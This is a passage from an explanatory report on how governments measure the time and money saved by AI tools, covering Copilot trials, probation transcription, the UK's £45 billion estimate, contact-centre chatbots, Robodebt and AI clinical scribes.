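The tax office's figure of 12 minutes is the most relevant for a department that plans to give Copilot to everyone, since most of its staff won't be volunteers. The figures in the 20s are reasonable for people who asked for Copilot and use it regularly, but nothing in the trials supports a figure of 43 minutes.

### Newer tools

Most of these trials tested the Copilot of late 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since, as Remote Labor Index scores show. A trial of the same design today might well find much larger savings, especially on slides and spreadsheets, where Copilot did worst.

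Government evaluations are published too slowly to keep up with the AI tools they assess. The work and pensions department published its results ten months after its trial ended. The Department for Business and Trade tried another AI tool, Redbox, between December 2024 and March 2025, but did not publish its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), until September 28, 2026.

Programmers have reported the largest savings. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports that more than 1,000 technology staff in 50 government organizations saved an average of 56 minutes a day using AI coding assistants. The government converted this into 28 working days a year, at the same rate it used to convert 26 minutes a day into 13 days. Code is a promising case because programmers can run it and see at once whether it works, so checking should use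 up less of the time saved.

*AI and the future of work* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot study that aims to measure productivity gains on workplace tasks in a representative sample of British workers.

AI agents, which carry out a whole task instead of helping with parts of it, will make some of this measurement easier. Microsoft added agents to Copilot partway through the cross-government trial, too late for the evaluators to include them. An official who hands over a whole report can compare the time she spent giving instructions and checking the result with an estimate of how long the report would have taken her, instead of guessing how much faster she typed. If the report would have taken six hours and she spends one hour on instructions and checks, she saves five. But if she would never have written the report herself, she has lost an hour, and agents will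 make it very easy to ask for such reports.

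## What becomes of the time that AI frees

What happens to an hour that an AI tool saves depends mainly on how an office organizes its work and what its managers decide.

Before the invented benefits office handed any claims to an AI system, its 100 caseworkers each decided 500 claims a year. Suppose an AI assistant had saved each of them one hour a week, or 45 hours over a working year. The office would have gained 4,500 hours, about as much as 2.7 caseworkers work in a year.

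| Use of the 4,500 hours | What the office gets | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget | Two fewer posts, worth $120,000 a year | The budget |
| More claims | About 1,350 extra decisions | The count of output |
| Better work on each claim | 5.4 more minutes per claim | Errors and appeals, if anyone tracks them |
| Rest | Less unpaid overtime | Staff turnover, eventually |
| Tasks of little worth | Longer reports and more meetings | Nowhere |

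When AI frees caseworkers' time, they can decide more claims only if there is a backlog. With five more minutes on a claim, a caseworker could phone someone about a missing payslip instead of refusing her. Letting caseworkers rest has some value to the office too, since those who get home on time may stay in the job longer.

Low-value work is the hardest use of freed time to spot. Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government, a think tank, expects "some kind of rebound effect, some kind of creation of new demand" from AI, which could include new layers of management, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. The public can also take up the freed time. In May 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, published a guide to using AI. The risks it lists include higher demand and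 more low-quality or repeated submissions, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. If claimants use AI to write ten-page appeals, caseworkers may spend the freed time reading them.

### Cash-releasing and non-cash-releasing savings

The UK government's efficiency framework sorts these results by their effect on spending. A cash-releasing saving directly reduces what a department spends on an activity, so the department can use the money elsewhere or return it to the Treasury. A non-cash-releasing saving is a benefit that leaves spending unchanged.

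In the framework's example, ten staff answer 100 queries an hour, and a new IT system lets them answer 150. If all ten stay, the saving is non-cash-releasing. If the department needs only 100 answers an hour, seven people can provide them, and three salaries become available. The productivity gain is the same in both cases, and according to the framework, the difference is a choice about budgets.

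Either kind of saving has to be net of costs, last into later years and not harm performance. Delaying a project by six months doesn't qualify, because it only moves the cost to the next year.

A non-cash-releasing saving can be worth more than a cash-releasing one. If the 50 extra answers go to people who used to give up on hold, the public may gain more from them than from saving three salaries. But shorter queues don't give the department money to pay the supplier of the new system, so it has to find that money elsewhere.

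### Why minutes seldom add up to a post

In the UK government's guidance on digital benefits, officials multiply the 26 minutes a day saved in the cross-government Copilot trial by its 20,000 participants and get the equivalent of a year's work by 1,130 people. No department can cut 1,130 jobs as a result, because the saved time is spread across 20,000 people at 26 minutes a day each.

In the tax office's trial, AI saved each person 12 minutes a day, so it would take 37 people to free one post. Those 37 would have to share all of the departing colleague's work, including the parts that AI doesn't help with. This is possible if all 37 process the same form, but not if one of them is the department's only expert on fishing quotas. The time saved also comes a few minutes at a time, such as after a meeting or an email, which makes it hard to use for a colleague's work. In the guidance, fewer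 posts are an outcome for "extreme cases", such as a chatbot that lets a department close a call center.

Large teams doing identical work are the exception. If ten of the benefits office's 100 caseworkers leave each year anyway, the remaining staff can use their saved hours to cover the claims of two who left. The manager has to decide to leave those two posts empty, but doesn't have to dismiss anyone.

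Even then, the time is useful only if it falls at the slowest step. If a second official must check every decision and the checkers are already fully occupied, the caseworkers' 1,350 extra decisions would join the checkers' queue, and no claimant would get her money sooner. If a claim takes eight weeks, six of them spent waiting for a doctor's report, an assistant that drafts the decision letter in seconds will barely change the wait. According to Digital Watch, the NAO notes in its guide that faster tasks don't automatically produce savings across an organization, especially where work still depends on approvals, governance or human judgment.

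Old computer systems cause some of the slow steps. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) gives the example of Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners. People can apply online, but caseworkers then retype the details into several older systems.

Few managers can see where such delays are. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) found that the civil service has no standard policy on recording staff time. Many services also have no single senior official in charge from start to finish. A manager of one step can report that it got faster without knowing whether the whole service did.

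### Probation officers and social workers

Probation officers in England and Wales supervise people serving community sentences or released from prison, and write up their meetings with them. Justice Transcribe, an AI tool from the Ministry of Justice, transcribes these meetings and drafts a summary. In October 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO) made it the first case study in its series *Productivity improvement*. The NAO says the tool is meant to give officers more time to protect the public and rehabilitate offenders, so the ministry was seeking a non-cash-releasing saving.

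The Ministry of Justice counted more than 1.2 million meetings summarized between October 2025 and July 2026 and multiplied them by 10 minutes to estimate a saving of about 200,000 hours. The 10 minutes is a "broad operational assumption" from the team reorganizing the probation workforce. The ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) calls the result illustrative and warns that it ignores differences in meeting length, summary quality and how officers use the tool.

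Officials have not always repeated those warnings when citing the number. As deputy prime minister, David Lammy said that trials had saved 25,000 hours by helping to transcribe more than 150,000 meetings, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI*. That is 10 minutes per meeting. Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* reports that the ministry later told Parliament that more than 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours, which again assumes about 10 minutes each. A total calculated this way grows only because staff use the tool more, so it would grow just as fast if the summaries got worse and officers spent longer correcting them.

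If the 10-minute figure is right, the tool would save about as much time over a full year as 150 full-time staff work. In March 2025 the service had 5,636 probation officers, 79% of its target and 1,479 too few, according to the National Audit Office's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak probation service performance*. The freed time would fill about a tenth of that gap, so managers could not use it to justify cutting posts.

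The saving per person is small. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, more than 12,000 people have the tool, and its use had reached a total of 1.5 million meetings by mid-September. On average, then, each person used it for about three meetings every four working days between July and mid-September, saving seven or eight minutes a day.

Some of the time AI frees may have been unpaid. One officer in the pilot told the Ministry of Justice that, for the first time, they had finished the notes on ten appointments the same day, and had left at 8 p.m. The next morning was free for other tasks instead of catching up. If officers used to write notes in unpaid evenings, getting that time back matters a good deal to them but saves the ministry no money.

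In *Measuring up*, Imogen Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, describes the institute's small study of social workers who use AI tools. The social workers hoped to spend less time on paperwork and more on their practice and their relationships with the people they help, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead.

Suppose AI saves a social worker with 20 families two hours a week. She can give each family six more minutes a week or take on a 21st family. Only the extra family raises her case count, by 5%, so a manager who has to show results on paper will tend to prefer it.

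The manager's choice is defensible, because a family on a waiting list gets no help at all, and its first visit may well do more good than six extra minutes for each of 20 families who already have a social worker. Parker replies that bigger caseloads could cause stress, resignations and less careful work, and so lower productivity. Even one resignation could cancel the gain in families served. If 20 social workers each took a 21st family and one quit, the other 19 would have 399 families between them, one fewer than the team had before.

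### The full cost of the tool

All these gains are before costs. The chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee listed some of those costs, such as licenses and cybersecurity. An office also has to pay for connecting the tool to existing records and for the time staff spend checking its output.

Parker reports that social workers differed significantly in how long they spent checking transcripts. In the UK government's trial of coding assistants, programmers used only 15% of the AI-written code without edits, according to *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

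The following calculation is for an invented agency with 1,000 staff, but it values their time using real totals for the British public sector. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*, gives staff costs as £260 billion in 2024-25 and headcount as 6.2 million at the end of 2025. That is about £42,000 per employee a year, or roughly £25 an hour.

| Yearly cost per user, invented agency | |
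|---|---|
| License | £240 |
| Security, maintenance and support | £60 |
| Connection to case records (£150,000 over three years) | £50 |
| Two hours of training | £50 |
| Total | £400 |

The number of minutes the tool must save each day to cover its cost is

m = 60C/(w × d × u)

where C is the yearly cost per user, w is the cost of an hour of staff time, d is the number of working days, and u is the share of the freed time that goes to work worth the wage. With C at £400, w at £25 and d at 225, the tool breaks even at 4.3 minutes a day if staff use every minute well, and at 8.5 if they use half.

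Suppose an AI tool saves 12 minutes a day, but checking its output takes three of them. The remaining nine minutes are worth £844 a year, so the tool pays for itself if staff put at least 47% of that time to good use. If the supplier doubles the price of a license, that share rises to 76%. At the original price, if checking takes eight minutes instead of three, the tool loses money even if staff use all the remaining time well.

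The test is harder for a finance director. The agency pays £350,000 a year, excluding training time, which requires no extra cash, and it has to remove nine posts to recover that from the pay bill. Saving nine minutes a day across 1,000 people frees time equal to 20 posts, so the agency must turn nearly half of this scattered time into removed posts. A tool can therefore be a good purchase for the public and still make the agency's budget worse.

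Gareth Davies, head of the NAO, described this squeeze in a speech covered in Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026). Departments used to buy software every few years from their capital budgets, but now they pay for it annually from the budget that also covers salaries. Davies asked who was making sure that Copilot licenses delivered enough to offset the added cost.

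### The £45 billion estimate

In January 2025 the UK government announced that digital technology could save the public sector more than £45 billion a year. In its review, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put this at 4–7% of public spending and attributed it to full digitization, not to AI alone. Ministers described the savings as money, and the government's press release compared them to the cost of running every primary school in the country for a year.

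A written answer to Parliament that April split the estimate into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud (the parts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding). The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), said officials had analyzed the civil service and scaled the results up to the wider public sector.

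The £36 billion is essentially a sum over job grades:

benefit = Σ (staff in grade × cost per person × share of time open to automation)

Politico obtained some of the figures for the share of work that is routine through freedom of information requests. Officials judged 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, to be routine, against 48% for executive officers and 0% for the most senior civil servants, Government Transformation reports. A thousand administrative assistants who cost £30,000 each would therefore add £18.6 million a year to the total. This calculation assumes that AI can do all the routine work and that people then do something equally valuable with the time.

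A newer official estimate uses a more detailed version of this method. The Government Digital Service had an AI model read 200,000 civil service job descriptions, identify more than 1.5 million tasks and score how far current AI tools could help with or take over each one. The resulting estimate for the civil service is £6.3 billion a year, which UK government guidance divides into £1.1 billion of cost reductions and £5.2 billion of productivity gains. By this estimate, only about a sixth of the benefit would reduce spending. If the same proportion held for the £36 billion, spending would fall by around £6 billion.

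In May 2025 a minister told Parliament that the estimate mixed cash-releasing and non-cash-releasing benefits and showed the "value at stake", according to Parallel Parliament, so its supporters can fairly say that it was never a budget. Such an estimate helps to find the jobs with the most routine work. It may also be too low. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a letter in which the minister for AI, Feryal Clark, called £36 billion the conservative figure and £72 billion the upper bound. AI systems have also become far more capable since officials made the estimate, so a new one might find more work open to automation.

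Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy gains at first, then a long tail of projects in which a year and a half of investment might save 1%.

The £45 billion estimate has serious weaknesses. Clark's letter gave no date for the benefits and said officials still had to work out the cost of the projects. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) argues that such estimates overlook departments' need for savings they can soon turn into cash. Parker objects to having AI judge which tasks AI can do, often without asking the people who do them. In October 2025 Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told MPs that £45 billion was a huge amount when most government spending goes on salaries or infrastructure, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn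 to shreds in parliament* (2025). In June 2026 the House of Commons science committee cited unsupported claims about the £45 billion as an example of the hype holding back digital reform, according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a summary of the committee's report.

By a rough calculation from staffing totals, £36 billion is 14% of what the public sector spends on staff, or about an hour a day from every employee, including nurses and firefighters. If all of them saved the 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported in the Copilot trial, the time would be worth £15 billion. If they saved the tax office's 12 minutes, it would be worth £7 billion. AI office assistants alone therefore won't deliver the £36 billion. Reaching that figure would take systems that do whole tasks and departments that reorganize around them.

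The 2025 Spending Review did not include the £45 billion. When asked why, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, said it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits. The review instead committed departments to efficiency gains of almost £14 billion by 2028-29.

### What departments reported

Departments have since begun to report their results. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), released on October 21, reports £16 billion of efficiencies and savings, or 4.1% of day-to-day budgets, against a target of 2%. About £9.2 billion is efficiencies, which means spending less for the same or more output, or getting more output for the same money. The other £7.2 billion is savings from sources such as lower demand, policy changes and canceled plans. The ministry for housing and local government reported £588 million of savings and only £7 million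 of efficiencies.

An efficiency is the difference between what a department spent and its baseline, which is what it would have expected to spend on the same output without the change. A department can therefore report an efficiency even when its spending rises. If the benefits office expected pay rises to increase its costs from $6 million to $6.2 million but spent $6.1 million, it would report an efficiency of $100,000. That figure is only as accurate as the baseline, and each department supplies its own figures. The Treasury checked them with departments' finance teams, but the NAO did not audit them.

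Technology and digital transformation is the smallest of the Treasury's categories of efficiencies, at £366 million, or 4% of the total, and it includes retiring old systems as well as automation. AI has no category of its own and is not among the Treasury's examples. The tax office saved about £26 million by cutting back IT licenses and hosting and retiring old systems. The Department for Work and Pensions saved about £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people had to call. Another example is LED lighting in health service buildings, worth about £2 million.

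Nobody can trace any part of the £16 billion to AI, but AI may have saved more than £366 million, since some of its savings could appear in other categories. The saving from a post cut thanks to an AI tool could appear under workforce, and the saving from a faster claims process under service redesign. Another £2.4 billion is in a category called "other", mostly because the health service in England reported only a single total. Where staff kept the time an AI assistant saved them and nobody measured any extra output, the department had no efficiency to report.

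The comparison with the £45 billion is also uneven, because that estimate covers the whole public sector over the long term, while the release covers one year of departments' budgets. Still, the government has chosen to measure progress this way. In its January 2026 roadmap, it repeats the £45 billion estimate and promises to start by tracking the digital efficiencies that central departments identify, according to HTN's *Roadmap for modern digital government sets out key aims* (2026). In July 2026 the NAO recommended that the Treasury first tell departments how to calculate workforce savings from digital tools, as Dunton reports. Without a common method, one department could count all the time its staff say they saved, while another counted only the posts it cut.

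## Chatbots and automated decisions: cases handled and cases resolved

When an AI system answers a citizen's question or decides her claim by itself, it saves whole calls and decisions, which are easier to count than minutes saved on emails. It is harder to find out whether the answer helped, because often only the citizen knows and nobody asks her.

### What a contact center counts

Contact centers answer the public's phone calls and online questions, and their managers usually track how many calls are handled, how many end without involving a human, and how long callers wait for a person. Each figure can improve while fewer people get what they need. A wrong answer still counts as a handled call. If a bot hangs up on a confused caller, the call counts as ended without a human, just as it would if the bot had solved her problem. Average wait times often leave out callers who gave up before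 reaching a person.

Suppose 10,000 people call a contact center each month, each with one problem. A call with an employee costs $10 and solves the problem 90% of the time. The center then adds a bot, which costs $0.50 a call and solves the problem for 40% of callers who never reach an employee.

| Invented contact center, one month | Before the bot | After |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who reach an employee | 8,000 | 4,000 |
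| Callers who deal only with the bot | 0 | 5,000 |
| Callers who hang up | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls handled | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Average wait for an employee | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Cost | $80,000 | $45,000 |
| Problems solved | 7,200 | 5,600 |

The center handles more calls, answers them faster and spends less, but it solves 1,600 fewer problems. The drop seems to come less from the bot than from the spending cut. If the center spent the $35,000 it saved on another 3,500 calls with employees, it would solve 3,150 more problems, for a total of 8,750. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a research organization, makes much the same point about US Social Security in AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, arguing that AI should be used to improve service rather than to cut staff.

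### Failure demand

Many people whose problem isn't solved will call again. The British management writer John Seddon named these extra contacts *failure demand*, meaning demand caused by a service not doing something, or not doing it right, the first time. CX Central's *Failure Demand in Contact Centres* describes how call volumes rose sharply after organizations moved their phone work into call centers, because people kept ringing back.

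If each call has a chance p of solving the problem, and people call until it is solved, each problem generates 1/p calls on average. A service that solves the problem on 80% of calls gets 1.25 calls per problem, and one that solves it on 50% gets two. The worse service handles 60% more calls for the same number of problems, which could look like higher output.

HMRC, the UK tax office, estimated that failure demand made up 72% of its calls in 2023-24, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024). The share was 65% in 2018-19, according to the National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service*. HMRC defines failure demand more broadly than Seddon does, since it includes calls caused by customers' own mistakes. Even so, a chatbot that told every caller when to expect a refund would handle many calls that faster refunds would have prevented.

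The Canada Revenue Agency gets 25 to 32 million calls a year from only 16 to 17 million different callers, according to briefing notes in its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Some of those people have several questions, but the notes also say that callers ring repeatedly because the agency can't answer every call.

### Social Security's phone bot

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, put an AI bot on its national helpline. The agency's Office of the Inspector General later audited its phone statistics. The audit report, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. It also explains how the agency calculated the figures, which matters more here.

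In the year to September 2025, the line received 93.5 million calls. Automation handled 34.7 million, employees handled about 33 million, and about 25 million ended without service. The agency counts the first two groups as callers served, and by that count it served 65% more people than the year before. But the number of calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million, which more than accounts for the increase. These figures suggest that employees served roughly four million fewer callers than in the previous year, although the watchdog didn't check the earlier year's data.

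The agency's headline measure of waiting, the average speed of answer, was 15.9 minutes for the year, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). This measure counts callers who immediately accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. About 9.3 million callers stayed on the line and waited 59 minutes on average, while 23.8 million got a callback after an average of 109 minutes. The average wait is about 17 minutes if every callback counts as zero, which is close to the official figure, and about 95 minutes if the time until the callback is included. The 95-minute figure overstates the burden because people can do other things while they wait for a callback, but they still have no answer until the call comes.

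Between January and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 100 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback fell from 152 minutes to 62. The average speed of answer improved most sharply in July, from 13.3 minutes to 7.5, when the agency moved about 1,000 field office employees onto the phones. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the added staff. The watchdog didn't examine how their absence affected the field offices.

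The bigger gap concerns calls that automation handled. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on first contact, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey. For callers who dealt only with automation, the agency relies on a general feedback form on its website. The Social Security Administration's *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements* nonetheless describes 90% of calls as "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks".

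Independent checks of the bot have been small. AARP, an organization for older Americans, called the helpline about 25 times in 2025. The bot couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and it responded to a question about estimating a benefit by referring the caller to the website. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot disconnected some clients once it had classified their question as answered, but said it had improved dramatically. In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, a former chief information officer of the agency says her team had held back a similar bot until its answers were consistent and accurate.

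The Social Security Administration has also changed which figures the public can see. Its commissioner told lawmakers that statistics on waiting were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, according to KFF Health News. More recent agency figures show 48.3 million calls to the national line in the seven months to April 2026, down 18% from a year earlier, with an average speed of answer of 8.4 minutes. A fall in calls is a better sign than a rise in calls handled, because it could mean that fewer people have to call again. But a new law had pushed calls unusually high in early 2025, and the latest total is almost the same as two years earlier.

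### Canada's tax lines and their chatbot

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) tested the agency's answers and also shows how misleading its call counts were. Between 2023-24 and 2024-25, calls accepted by the phone system rose from 19.6 million to 24.6 million. Calls answered by an agent fell from 12.5 million to 10.4 million, because the agency had cut its agents by 22% and the automated service took twice as many calls. The system sent 8.6 million calls to the automated service without offering the caller an agent.

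Auditors then placed 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked general tax questions. Agents gave accurate answers 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. The agency's own reviewers had reported 94% accuracy for 2024-25. Most of the gap comes from the kind of question asked, since about 80% of calls concern the caller's own account. In recordings of such calls, the auditors found 93% accuracy on individual taxes and 98% on benefits, but only 71% on business taxes.

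The agency's quality checks were also too generous. Its reviewers had rated every business-tax call in the auditors' sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged only half of those calls complete. The agency's satisfaction rate of 77% came from surveys of fewer than 2% of answered calls, and complaints about the service had risen 145% in three years. Agents had little reason to be careful, since accuracy and completeness made up 9% of their performance score, compared with 45% for keeping calls short and sticking to the schedule.

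The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, which got two right. Other public AI tools got five right. Six questions are far too few to measure accuracy, and the gap could be due to chance. Charlie was also at a disadvantage because it held only personal income tax content, as the Auditor General told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). It followed fixed rules instead of generating its answers, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its failures reveal little about current AI.

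Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, had cost more than C$18 million and taken about 18 million questions, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). That is about a dollar per question, but if only a third of its answers were right, each right answer cost about three dollars. Nobody has counted how many people who got a wrong answer then phoned an agent or filed an incorrect return.

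The agency has since introduced a generative chatbot, which scored about 90% in tests before release. If it keeps that accuracy on general tax questions from real users, it would be a large improvement on the human agents, who were right 17% of the time.

### A chatbot that tested well

The best published evidence is for a different Canadian chatbot, AI Answers, which responds to questions about federal services using only government web pages and links to the page it relied on. The Government of Canada (2025) describes three trials between June 2025 and January 2026, with 7,851 questions in all. Reviewers, mostly human experts from the departments concerned, graded a large sample of the answers. Accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third. It was almost the same in English and French.

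The reviewers also separated answers without errors from answers that were both fully correct and useful. In the second trial, 95% of answers were accurate but only 80.5% met the higher standard, up from 66% in the first. The trial with the most accurate answers had the lowest share of positive user feedback. That share fell from 88% to 77% and then 65% as the trials moved to harder subjects such as employment insurance and public service pensions.

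The trials also measured whether answers replaced other work. In the second trial, 21% of the people who rated an answer helpful said it had saved them a call or a visit. Since 77% of the feedback was positive, that is about one in six respondents. This is a much better basis for estimating savings than counting every question as a call avoided, which would overstate savings about sixfold. The estimate still depends on people who chose to respond, and on their guess that they won't need to call later. In its guidance, the Government of Canada (2026) tells departments to judge such tools by the accuracy of the answers and by how many users say their problem was solved, instead of by usage.

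Britain's GOV.UK Chat also improved in testing. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, and that the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% applies to the questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. User satisfaction was 64%, based on 45 survey responses.

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes tax guidance for the public, asked GOV.UK Chat a range of tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) found accuracy below 90%, though the sample was small and covered only tax. When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise. But tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the rise in the house's value since acquiring it. An average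 accuracy score gives this error the same weight as a wrong opening time.

### What wrong decisions cost

A wrong decision on a benefit claim does harm whether or not the claimant relies on it. The invented benefits office from the first section saved $2.16 million by letting an AI system decide 20,000 claims, assuming its decisions were as good as the caseworkers'. Suppose instead that the AI gets 10% of those claims wrong, where caseworkers would have got 4% wrong. That is 2,000 errors instead of 800, or 1,200 extra. If each extra error costs the office $300 to correct, the saving falls by $360,000, to $1.8 million. If each also costs the claimant $1,500, claimants lose $1.8 million in total, which cancels out the remaining saving.

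The break-even point has a simple formula. The office saves $108 on each claim that the AI decides. If k is the cost of correcting an error and h the harm to the claimant, the saving vanishes when the AI's error rate exceeds the caseworkers' by

g = 108/(k + h)

| Harm to the claimant per error | Extra errors that cancel the saving, with k at $300 |
|---|---|
| $0 | 36 per 100 claims |
| $500 | 13.5 per 100 claims |
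| $1,500 | 6 per 100 claims |
| $5,000 | 2 per 100 claims |

The office's own accounts match the first row, so by those accounts even a system that makes errors very often looks worthwhile. The result also depends on which claims the AI takes. If it takes the simple ones, the saving is only $960,000, and with the same 1,200 extra errors, a harm of $500 each would cancel it. The formula can also add to the AI's value. A system that erred on 2% of claims would make 400 fewer errors than the caseworkers, which would be worth another $720,000 at $1,800 each.

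The harm, h, is the hardest number to get. When an office wrongly withholds a benefit, h should include what the delay does to the claimant, such as late fees, a high-interest loan or a lost tenancy. It should exclude the benefit itself, because that money stays with the taxpayer and the office may pay it later. Wrong approvals also do harm, because they spend public money on people who don't qualify and may leave those people with a debt.

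The office pays the $300 to correct an error only if someone notices it and complains. If a third of the 1,200 people do, the office spends $120,000 instead of $360,000, and its saving looks larger because the other 800 errors go uncorrected.

AI errors also tend to repeat. A caseworker who misapplies a rule affects her 500 claims a year, while a system that misapplies it may get every similar claim wrong. The system's error is easier to find and to fix all at once, but it may have affected many people by then.

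### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed rules and no AI, is the best-known case of this. It began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. The government compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with the yearly income on their tax records. Where the two differed and the person didn't supply proof, the system divided the yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated the result as their earnings for each.

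Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the next six months. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those in which she earned nothing. The system would flag her as having hidden income and send her a debt notice. She could clear herself only by finding old payslips, so she had to do the checking that officials used to do.

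The scheme looked efficient because it raised far more debts with far less staff time. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved the main class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government had to repay that money with A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. It therefore owed about A$1.78 for every dollar it had collected, before legal and administrative costs.

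A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. No compensation figure fully includes that harm, and accounts of the scheme's savings had left it out.

Robodebt averaged people's earnings, which was bound to fail for anyone with irregular income. Many current AI systems don't have this flaw, and a modern system could read payslips and ask questions. But the scheme's managers also counted debts raised as money saved, and that measure could still mislead them if they used an AI system with a 1% error rate.

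### Costs moved onto citizens

When a public service cuts its spending, citizens often spend more time using it. Callers to HMRC and their agents spent 7.0 million hours waiting for an adviser in 2022-23, up from 3.2 million in 2019-20, according to the National Audit Office. Advisers spent 4.7 million hours handling calls. At £20 an hour, a generous value for time on hold, the extra 3.8 million hours of waiting would be worth £76 million, about the same as the £75 million a year that the Treasury had asked HMRC to save on customer service by 2024-25. Much of the extra waiting had causes other than the savings, but the Treasury's figure does not account for any of the callers' time.

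Automated checks can burden both the government and the people it serves. In April 2025 Social Security began requiring people who changed their bank details to prove their identity in person if an automated system flagged an anomaly. The agency estimated that this would affect 5.8 million people and cost the government nearly $1.2 billion, or about $200 per person, mostly in staff time. KFF Health News reports that one woman whose bank had changed its routing number lost her payments, borrowed from her family and traveled 30 minutes to an office to fix the problem.

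Chatbots also leave users to check the answers. LITRG advises people who use GOV.UK Chat to read the whole answer, follow the links and take screenshots, because taxpayers remain responsible for getting their tax right. If 100,000 people each spend five minutes checking an answer, they spend more than 8,000 hours in total. They may have spent even longer searching the website, but a fair comparison has to include the checking time.

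### When citizens use AI too

AI also makes it easier to write to the government. Weixin Liang of Stanford University and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported on Objector, a British service that scans planning applications and drafts objections for £45.

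This evidence is better at showing that people use AI to write to public bodies than at showing how much work this adds. The share of complaints written with AI could rise without any increase in the total, if people who would have complained anyway now use AI to write. To measure the added work, an agency would have to track how many letters it gets per decision and how long each takes to answer.

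Extra appeals can be worth their cost if enough of them overturn wrong refusals. Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims a year, and AI letter writers raise the share of refused claimants who appeal from 10% to 25%. At $300 each, the 1,500 extra appeals cost $450,000. If 500 of them overturn wrong refusals that would each have cost the claimant $1,500, the public has a net gain of $300,000. If only 100 do, it has a net loss of $300,000. Complaints to the consumer bureau give some reason for optimism, since Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin found that people who wrote with AI were more likely to get relief from the financial firm. AI may help people with good cases explain them, or firms may give way more easily to a well-written letter.

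## Health care: records, screening and patient care

Researchers have tested AI more carefully in health care than in most government offices, partly because medicine already relied on randomized trials. Many of the AI trials test scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to correct and sign.

### Trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 physicians from 14 specialties. Researchers randomly assigned them to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or work as before. After two months, Nabla had cut the recorded time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX had cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

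Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it cut the time spent writing their notes by about a third. But a hospital that buys a scribe for everyone should expect an overall saving closer to 9.5%, unless it can get physicians to use it more.

A Wisconsin trial by Afshar and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which all clinicians get the ambient AI scribe but in random order, so those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

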